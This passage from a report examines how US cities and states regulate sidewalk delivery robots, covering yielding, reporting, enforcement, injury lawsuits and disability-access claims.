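Kirkland and Auburn also protect children by limiting when and where robots can operate. Kirkland keeps robots off designated school walking routes for the 30 minutes before school starts and the 30 minutes after it ends. Auburn bars them from school zones while children are present or the warning beacons are flashing. Neither rule depends on the robot recognizing a child. Auburn's rule is more cautious because it also covers children who stay late for sports practice.

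### Supervision, sound and light

San Francisco requires an operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot, close enough to walk to it in about seven seconds if it gets stuck. This protects people during the test but, as with Pennsylvania's first phase, shows little about how the robot would behave alone. None of the five texts limits how many robots a remote operator may supervise at once.

A remote operator can also cause an accident. After one of Coco's robots broke a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, the company said the glass had been hard to detect in the muted light and an operator had decided to steer around a post and through the shelter. GRASP Lab reports that Coco told operators never to do this again and gave them more training. According to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), a person always monitors Coco's robots, whereas Serve's largely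 drive themselves. Constant monitoring did not prevent the crash, so a permit should cover what operators may do as well as whether a robot must have one.

Los Angeles requires each robot to carry a sign in Braille and raised letters so that blind people can identify it and report a problem. The sign helps someone who has found a stopped robot, but it doesn't help anyone avoid a moving one. San Francisco requires robots to make a warning noise whenever they are operating. This is more useful to a blind pedestrian than Kirkland's bell, which rings only within 25 feet, although on a busy street the bell would ring almost constantly too.

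The Los Angeles rules also require a robot's lights to stay on for at least 90 seconds after it stops during a trip. A company has two hours from the city's notice to deal with a broken robot, so the robot could stand unlit on a dark sidewalk for most of that time. But the same clause also describes the lights as "always-on," and the department could rely on that phrase to require them to stay lit.

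Equipment meant to make a robot visible can itself injure people. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner in Chicago, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. He needed stitches. None of the permit texts requires such a flag to be soft or flexible.

### Stuck robots and missing records

Cities give companies between 30 minutes (Kirkland) and two hours (Los Angeles) to move a robot that blocks a sidewalk. Auburn allows one hour, or 48 hours if the broken robot is neither a hazard nor in the way. In Kirkland and Auburn, the clock starts when the company learns of the problem, which could be when the robot sends an alert. In Los Angeles, it starts when the city notifies the company. If a robot breaks down on a ramp in Los Angeles at 3 a.m. and the city learns of it and notifies the company at 6 a.m., the two-hour limit allows it to stay until 8 a.m., though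 it would already be violating the dwelling rule.

If a robot loses its connection and the operator cannot take over, the D.C. Code requires it to stop off the roadway. A curb ramp is off the roadway, so a robot could comply by stopping on one, leaving someone who needs the ramp stuck in the crosswalk. Adding "and clear of any curb ramp" to the requirement would close this gap.

Under most reporting rules, a company would not have to report that its robot blocked a wheelchair user. The District Department of Transportation asks people to report dangerous robots to the company that runs them, but also lets people contact the department directly. The company has to tell the department only about incidents involving injury or property damage. Los Angeles requires reports on collisions, theft, vandalism and hacking.

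San Francisco requires companies to report violations of the operating rules every month, along with public complaints. Yielding is one of those rules, so a company must tell the city when it knows its robot failed to yield, but it may not know. In Kirkland, the complaint line goes to the city instead, so the company cannot decide which complaints count.

Auburn has the best rule on evidence. A company must give the police all its video and logs within 24 hours of an incident that causes an injury or at least $1,000 in damage. These could show who was steering and how long the robot stood still. But the rule would not cover a wheelchair user who waited in the road for a minute and was unhurt.

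Kirkland requires each company to swear that it will not store more data than it needs for navigation and delivery. This protects passersby, but it could also lead a company to delete video that would prove a violation of the five-second limit. The city could make an exception and let a robot keep a short clip for a few weeks when it stays on a ramp near a person for more than five seconds.

Los Angeles gets data on robots' movements through the Mobility Data Specification, a standard format that companies use to send vehicle locations to cities. The data could show which corners robots tend to stop at. But GPS locations are often off by several meters, and a curb ramp may be only four feet wide, so an inspector would still need a picture to prove that a robot was on the ramp.

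### Asking disabled residents

Los Angeles requires each applicant to submit a plan for reaching older and disabled people and to attend meetings with disability organizations, but the rules do not require companies to respond to what they hear. Auburn requires less outreach. Each company must send the state's Department of Services for the Blind a yearly notice with a picture of the robot and contact details. The notice may help blind residents learn that robots are coming, but companies do not have to ask them what they need.

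Washington, DC, tests the robots instead. According to the announcement *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices*, every company with a permit passed a field test of how its robots interact with disabled pedestrians. The announcement does not give the criteria for passing. If the city published a pass mark, such as clearing a ramp within five seconds, inspectors could also apply it to robots on the street.

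DDOT then limits each company to 25 robots and one square mile for three months. Companies can expand if they meet the permit terms. Testing with disabled volunteers first makes sense because they find the obvious faults before anyone meets the robots by surprise.

### San Francisco's cap and Chicago's pilot

San Francisco limits the public's exposure to sidewalk robots by keeping their numbers small. A permit covers three robots for 180 days, and two extensions can bring the total to 360 days. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* also restricts tests to districts zoned for production, distribution and repair, away from streets with many serious crashes. The public works director must hold a hearing on every application, and anyone who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Board of Supervisors.

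Chicago has allowed robot delivery services to grow while it studies their effects. According to Grocery Dive, the idea came from a trial of Starship robots at the University of Illinois Chicago, which asked the city to let the trial expand into the surrounding neighborhood. Coco started in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025. By spring 2026, they had about 100 robots in the city.

The difference in scale matters for safety and for evidence. Suppose each robot makes ten deliveries a day and meets 30 people on each, one in 200 of whom uses a wheelchair. San Francisco, with nine robots, would have about 14 encounters a day with wheelchair users, and Chicago, with 100, would have 150. If the robots failed to yield in 1% of these encounters, there would be about one failure a week in San Francisco and ten or eleven in Chicago.

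Chicago could also learn sooner how often robots fail when they encounter wheelchair users. A single San Francisco permit would produce about 1,600 such encounters in 360 days, enough to show a failure rate below roughly one in 540 if no failures occurred. Chicago's robots would produce that many in 11 days. San Francisco's real number would be much lower, because few people walk through industrial districts. But Chicago would benefit from its larger number only if somebody recorded the encounters, and the companies' monthly reports to the city are no substitute for independent observation.

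In December 2025, Chicago added a category for sidewalk robots to 311, its non-emergency service line. The city receives these complaints directly and can use them to see where problems cluster, but like the petition, they cannot show how often the robots fail.

### Who decides in Chicago?

Chicago's 50 aldermen have in practice been able to stop robot companies from expanding in their wards. In early 2026, Coco and Serve wanted to operate throughout the 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park and Logan Square. Alderman Daniel La Spata held an online meeting on February 2 and then surveyed residents. WBEZ Chicago reported that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with the plan, and La Spata turned it down. Coco kept its existing area east of Wood Street, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026).

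About 500 people responded to the survey, according to Briefly's news summary *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. A Chicago ward has roughly 55,000 residents, so fewer than one in 100 took part, and they were self-selected. If only half of all residents strongly disagreed, the survey would have produced the same result if those residents were about five times as likely as the others to respond. That is possible if the opponents were angry. The survey is good evidence of strong opposition, but not of how most of the ward felt.

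The 1st Ward's refusal did not set the pattern for the whole city. Alderman Bill Conway, whose 34th Ward was an early testing ground, had received only a handful of questions by December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. On the South Side, Serve Robotics' publicity post *"Free Lunch on the Robots" Comes to Chicago's 6th Ward* describes a launch event with free meals from local restaurants. A speaker quoted there welcomed the pilot "on our terms" and said that new technology too often reached the South Side last.

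The ward system lets residents decide whether they want robots, but not how the robots should behave. A vote is also a poor way to protect a small group. If 80% of a ward liked the robots and 1% could not get past them, a survey would favor expansion. The organizer of the petition against the robots asked for published safety and accessibility data, a public hearing and clear rules, which would be more useful to that 1%.

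The council has until May 2027 to decide whether to continue the pilot. It could make expansion depend on a measured standard, such as the share of ramps that robots clear within five seconds, and still let aldermen close particular sidewalks.

### One set of rules, or many?

Companies that work in many cities have good reasons to want uniform rules. A 150-pound Avride robot exceeds the weight limits in Los Angeles, Washington and Kirkland, and meeting them would require different hardware. The crash-dummy tests give little support for the differences between limits of 90, 100 and 120 pounds, because a child's head injuries hardly depended on the robot's weight in that range. A single national weight limit would probably reduce safety very little and would save companies from building several models.

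A company can change its robots' top speed for each city in software. At the same weight, a robot traveling at DC's limit of 10 mph has about 11 times as much kinetic energy as one at San Francisco's limit of 3 mph. A city with crowded sidewalks has a strong case for setting a lower limit than a quiet suburb does.

Most of the other differences are also easy to handle. Kirkland bans robots from road shoulders, whereas Pennsylvania requires them to use the shoulder where practicable, but a company can program its robots to follow the rule that applies where they are. Yielding rules need not conflict. A company that programmed its whole fleet to clear ramps within five seconds, and never to wait on one, would comply almost everywhere and would have only one behavior to test.

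Serve's chief executive argues that each robot delivery replaces a car trip, so limits on robots put more cars on the road. That is a fair objection to San Francisco's cap of nine robots if the orders would otherwise travel by car, but some would go by bicycle or on foot, and some customers would not order. The argument is much weaker against a yielding rule, which delays a delivery by a few seconds and does not reduce the number of robots.

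Cities know their sidewalks, pay for repairs and answer complaints. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring using data and revenue from the robots to improve sidewalks. A robot that already measures its surroundings could help find sidewalks narrower than five feet, where Kirkland and Auburn ban robots.

Both cities regulate under the same Washington statutes, so one state can have both common and local rules. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly risks leaving too little room for local rules. It would authorize the robots in pedestrian areas across the state "notwithstanding any other provision of law," on conditions that include being able to make a controlled stop. A company could use the quoted phrase to challenge a refusal like the one in the 1st Ward.

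### What happens when a company breaks the rules?

None of the six cities appears to have announced a fine for a robot's failure to yield. After the two bus-shelter crashes, Chicago's departments told the companies they were responsible for the cost of repairs. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose," GovTech reported. Repair bills encourage companies to avoid breaking glass, but a robot that blocks a wheelchair user causes no damage that the city can bill for.

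Small fines do little if inspectors rarely see the violation. If Auburn caught one failure in 1,000, its $200 fine would cost a company an average of 20 cents per failure. Losing a permit or part of a fleet is a much stronger threat, though a city may hesitate to carry it out over a single blocked ramp. In Los Angeles, the department can reduce the number of robots a company is allowed if the company ignores complaints made through the city's 311 system, which gives the department a penalty between a warning and a ban.

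Inspections would be practical under a rule like Kirkland's, which protects anyone within 25 feet, because an inspector would not have to wait for a wheelchair user to arrive. The busy campus sites in the Arizona video study had about 16 robot passes an hour, so an inspector at an equally busy ramp would see about 128 in an eight-hour day. If robots overstayed on one pass in 50, the inspector would have a 92% chance of catching at least one violation, provided that other people were usually nearby. A company that expected a few unannounced inspections a year would have a good reason to fix the problem first.

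## What can a person do when a robot fails to yield?

Inspectors will miss most failures to yield, so cities and states depend on the public to report them, but reporting can be hard. It took Li Gordon-Washington about ten phone calls and half a day to report an Uber Eats robot that bumped into her from behind at 15th and Locust Streets in Philadelphia in spring 2026. The robot "kept coming at me, like once or twice more," she says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*. She had only a scratch, but the robot weighed about 150 pounds, and she worried about children and older people.

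### Where her complaint stalled

Avride puts a QR code and a phone number on its robots. These help if the robot is parked, but few people can scan a code on a robot that is driving away, and a blind person may not know the code is there. Avride's cars are easier to identify because they have license plates, and Avride's *First Responder Interaction Plan* tells emergency crews to give the plate number when they call the company's hotline. To report a robot, the company's name and the exact place and time should be enough, since the company can look up which robot was there.

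Uber's support representative did not seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia. An Avride representative offered to file a report with the company's insurer, although Gordon-Washington said she was not making a claim. The state's Bureau of Consumer Protection called the incident "a first" and sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's rides but not its robots. She also told the offices of the mayor and her council member. A 311 dispatcher suggested filing a police report.

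The agency she needed was PennDOT, which takes complaints about delivery robots by email. Avride had already reported the incident to the department, as companies must do within 24 hours. PennDOT said this was the first officially reported robot incident in Pennsylvania. The department can suspend a company that breaks the reporting rules and revoke a company's authorization if its robots cannot operate safely.

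The state did find out about the incident, but from Avride. The company told the newspaper that its robot had made "minor contact" while completing a turn, which does not explain why it would have come at her again. If PennDOT has only Avride's report, it may not know about that part of her account. Philadelphia could solve much of the problem by having 311 forward complaints about robots to PennDOT.

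The state may never record that a robot blocked a ramp unless the person who needed the ramp reports it by email. The email should give the place and time, how long the robot stayed, and what the person had to do, such as wait in the road.

### Getting the video

The company that a complaint is about usually has the best evidence. According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024), campus police forces have instructions to contact Starship immediately after any incident so that the company can "lead" the investigation.

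Police can still get the footage. After a Starship robot knocked down a parking attendant in Tempe, Arizona, the company gave campus police its video, and an officer wrote that the video supported her account. Gordon-Washington felt that a police report would waste police resources. That is understandable for a scratch, but anyone with a real injury should file a report.

A person can also ask the company in writing to keep the video. The company may refuse to hand it over, but a court can penalize the company for deleting evidence if it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

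The request should also cover the robot's logs. When two students took a Starship robot into their dorm, the company had no video because the robot was idle, but its data showed that the robot had moved vertically. Police said the students had put it in an elevator. A robot standing idle on a sidewalk may have logged where it was and for how long, even if its cameras were off.

### Federal reports cover cars but not sidewalk robots

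In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars, and it publishes data from the reports. It can also investigate quickly, as it did within a week of the Santa Monica crash.

The Philadelphia Inquirer could not find a federal agency that handles complaints about sidewalk robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested trying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An NHTSA spokesperson said that a slow robot that travels mostly on sidewalks is not legally a motor vehicle, and referred complaints to state and local authorities.

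That answer suits a Starship robot better than DoorDash's Dot, which is much faster and also uses roads. NHTSA has authority over vehicles made "primarily for use on public streets, roads, and highways," so it may eventually have to decide whether that includes Dot.

Without federal reports, each state may see only its own incidents. PennDOT's records showed a single bump involving an Avride robot. About six months earlier, a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, had broken his collarbone in a collision with another Avride robot.

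### Three injury claims

The Tempe attendant, Trudy Perez, was 73 when the robot hit her on September 22, 2023. She waited for it to pass and walked behind it. It reversed into her and knocked her down. According to the police report, it moved forward a few feet and reversed toward her again while she was on the ground. She had a four-inch cut on her arm and trouble walking. Doctors later found a spinal fracture, according to her lawsuit.

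Starship told 404 Media that its robot touched her at "extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle." That could explain why it first reversed, but the officer who watched the video saw no vehicle or other obstacle in front of the robot when it reversed the second time. Police did not charge or cite the company. A Starship employee asked the police for her contact details to offer her insurance information and "promo codes."

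Perez has sued Starship for negligence and for using a defective product, and accuses it of failing to yield, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Starship blames her negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, according to Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026). News reports from July 2026 mention no ruling. Arizona generally allows two years to sue over an injury, so the filing date could matter, but Carey does not list lateness among Starship's defenses.

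The Jersey City cyclist, Conor Shannon, was riding home on October 22, 2025, when an Avride robot moved into his bike lane. He went over the handlebars, broke his collarbone and suffered a concussion. He says he lost consciousness, according to the Newsweek story *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (Miami Herald, 2026). A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 New York that the robot pulled directly into his path. She blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it drove on.

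Avride declined to discuss the crash because of the legal dispute. The company says on its website that collisions with people are "out of the question." Shannon had not sued by mid-May 2026, but Cortright reported in July that Shannon still planned to. New Jersey generally allows two years to sue, so he has until October 2027.

An Austin cyclist has sued Avride, seeking up to $250,000 over a collision on September 10, 2024. Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025) reports that Avride denies the allegations and says the cyclist's own negligence contributed. Both sides want a jury trial, according to US 105. In early October 2025, the court's docket showed no evidence from either side.

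### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A law that requires robots to yield makes this easier, because breaking a safety law is often proof of carelessness, or at least strong evidence of it. The Austin cyclist also alleges a failure to yield. KFYO quoted an Avride spokesperson as saying that the company's robots have to give way to pedestrians, bicycles, motorbikes and cars, which may help his case.

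Companies often blame the injured person, because this can reduce what the company owes. If an Arizona jury valued Perez's injuries at $200,000 and found her 20% at fault, Starship would owe at most $160,000. Under Texas law, the Austin cyclist would get nothing if the jury found him more than 50% responsible. Perez does not seem to have done anything wrong, since most people would expect to be able to walk behind a robot that had just gone past.

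A company generally has to pay for all the harm it caused, even if an earlier injury or frailty made that harm worse, but not for problems the person already had. Without this rule, claims would be weakest for the older and disabled people whom robots can hurt most.

In a product liability claim, Perez would have to show that a defect made the robot unreasonably dangerous and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. Her lawyers blame the robot's software and sensors. They would probably need an engineer to explain what went wrong and show that a safer design was practical, such as one that stops the robot from reversing when someone is behind it. Starship might argue that product liability does not apply because it keeps the robots and sells only deliveries.

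More than one company may be responsible. AZ Big Media lists the operating company, the manufacturer, a remote operator and the programmer as possibilities. Shannon plans to sue Uber and Avride. An injured person often cannot know who made the mistake until a court orders the companies to share their records, so it makes sense to name several defendants at first.

A person who wins a claim may still not collect the full amount. An attorney told KYMA that Arizona requires at least $100,000 of insurance on each robot, while Carey gives $10,000. The higher figure is probably right, because it is also the minimum in several other states. A serious spinal injury can cost more than either amount, and a small company may be unable to pay the rest.

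### If a teleoperator was steering

When a teleoperator steers a robot into someone, the case looks more like an ordinary driving accident. An employer is generally liable for mistakes its employees make on the job, so the injured person may not need to prove anything about the software. The main evidence would be the robot's video and logs, along with how many other robots the operator was supervising. If the operator couldn't see behind the robot, the company may have been negligent in letting anyone reverse it.

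Even if software was steering, the operator may have been negligent in failing to stop the robot. Perez's lawsuit accuses an unnamed operator of either failing to intervene or steering the robot into her. Someone should have been watching the robot, according to Arizona's monitoring rule and Starship's account of its service. But 404 Media reported that Starship robots at a North Carolina university sometimes waited at traffic lights for up to 15 minutes, apparently for remote help.

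The second reversal is stronger evidence against the operator than the first. If the robot was half a meter from Perez and reversed at half a meter per second, it would have reached her in one second, probably too soon for anyone to react. But after she fell, an operator who was watching would have had time to see her on the ground and keep the robot still. If nobody was watching, Starship may have broken the monitoring rule.

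### Disability law and the scooter cases

A wheelchair user who waits behind a robot for a minute has no medical bills, so a negligence claim would be worth little. Disability law may help because it protects access itself. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits state and local governments from excluding disabled people from public services. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that these governments must therefore keep sidewalks accessible, and Syracuse University describes a similar ruling about sidewalks in Los Angeles.

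Disabled Californians used this law when rental scooters began to clutter sidewalks. Dee Ann Evans, who is blind, sued Oakland, Richmond and the scooter companies Bird and Lime because scooters had blocked her path and tripped her. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on her claims in *Order re Motions to Dismiss* (November 2019). Four people with disabilities brought a similar case in San Diego, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled on it in *Montoya v. City of San Diego* (2020).

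| Claim | Oakland and Richmond | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| ADA claim against the city | Allowed to proceed | Allowed to proceed |
| ADA claim against scooter companies | Not ruled on | Dismissed |
| California Disabled Persons Act claim against scooter companies | Allowed to proceed | Dismissed |
| Public nuisance claim against scooter companies | Allowed to proceed | Not ruled on |

The San Diego residents sued the companies under Title III of the ADA, which covers businesses that run places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. Judge Jeffrey Miller ruled that a sidewalk is not such a place. He also ruled that scooters are not "architectural barriers" under Title III, because they constantly move.

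Chhabria allowed the case against the companies to continue under state law. California's Disabled Persons Act applies to any company that "denies or interferes with" a disabled person's use of the sidewalk. Bird and Lime blamed careless customers, but Chhabria said it was predictable that some customers would leave scooters in the way.

Neither ruling was a final victory, because both judges had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. Chhabria was "somewhat skeptical" that Evans could prove hers. The San Diego court later refused to order immediate changes, partly because the residents had waited two years to ask, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Montoya v. City of San Diego*. The court also found that they had shown some inconvenience but not irreparable injury.

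In a 2022 settlement, San Diego agreed, among other things, to send hotels flyers about scooter rules and to update its website, according to Disability Rights California's *Montoya et al. v. Bird Rides, Inc. et al*. The lawsuit may have had more effect before the settlement. Four months after it began, the city passed an ordinance that gave companies three hours to collect a badly parked scooter once the city notified them.

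### Would these arguments work against robots?

The argument is stronger in one way against a robot company than against a scooter company. A robot company cannot blame a careless customer, because its own software or staff decide where the robot stops. In California, a wheelchair user stuck behind a robot could therefore make a good argument under the Disabled Persons Act. A Title III claim would probably fail, as it did against the scooter companies, because robots move even more than rental scooters.

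Restaurants are an exception because Title III covers them. Miller noted that the scooter companies had no connection to a physical shop or restaurant, whereas a delivery robot often carries orders for one. If robots waiting for orders kept a wheelchair user out of a restaurant, she might have a claim against the restaurant. She would not have that claim if a robot blocked her farther down the street.

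A city that licenses robots has chosen to allow them on its sidewalks, which goes beyond failing to act. Strict permit rules would help the city defend itself, but only if it enforced them. In Pennsylvania, the state authorizes the robots, so a claim might have to target PennDOT. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state agencies as well as cities, including public universities such as Arizona State.

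The main difficulty is that robots usually move on. A scooter can lie on a curb ramp all day, yet Chhabria wrote that temporary obstructions do not violate the ADA on their own. He let Evans's case continue because she alleged that many scooters together caused a lasting and widespread problem.

Suppose robots block one ramp in 100 and a wheelchair user needs ten ramps on each trip. Robots would hold her up on nearly 10% of trips (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 70 times a year if she made two trips a day. To prove this, she would need records that cities and companies rarely keep.

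A single blocked ramp may be enough to support a claim against a city if somebody gets hurt. The closest precedent is *Cohen v. City of Culver City* (2014), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. A vendor's display had blocked a curb ramp during a car show, and a man with dementia fell while going around it. The court revived his claim against the city and rejected the argument that he could have taken a slightly longer route to another ramp. A city could expect the same rejection if it argued that a wheelchair user in Emily Ackerman's position could have used a different corner.

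Fear of robots would probably not support a claim. In a footnote, Chhabria doubted that fear of moving scooters could count as a denial of access. A blind person who avoids a street because robots might hit her has lost the use of it, but she would have a stronger claim if a robot had blocked or struck her there.

Someone who wants to bring an access claim should write down each incident. Chhabria dismissed the claims of three other people because they had described "widespread" encounters with scooters without giving specific examples. A person can also file an ADA complaint without a lawyer. Local governments with at least 50 employees must have a procedure for these complaints, and anyone can complain to the federal government, generally within 180 days. Unlike an injury claim, an ADA complaint can be about a robot that never touched anyone.
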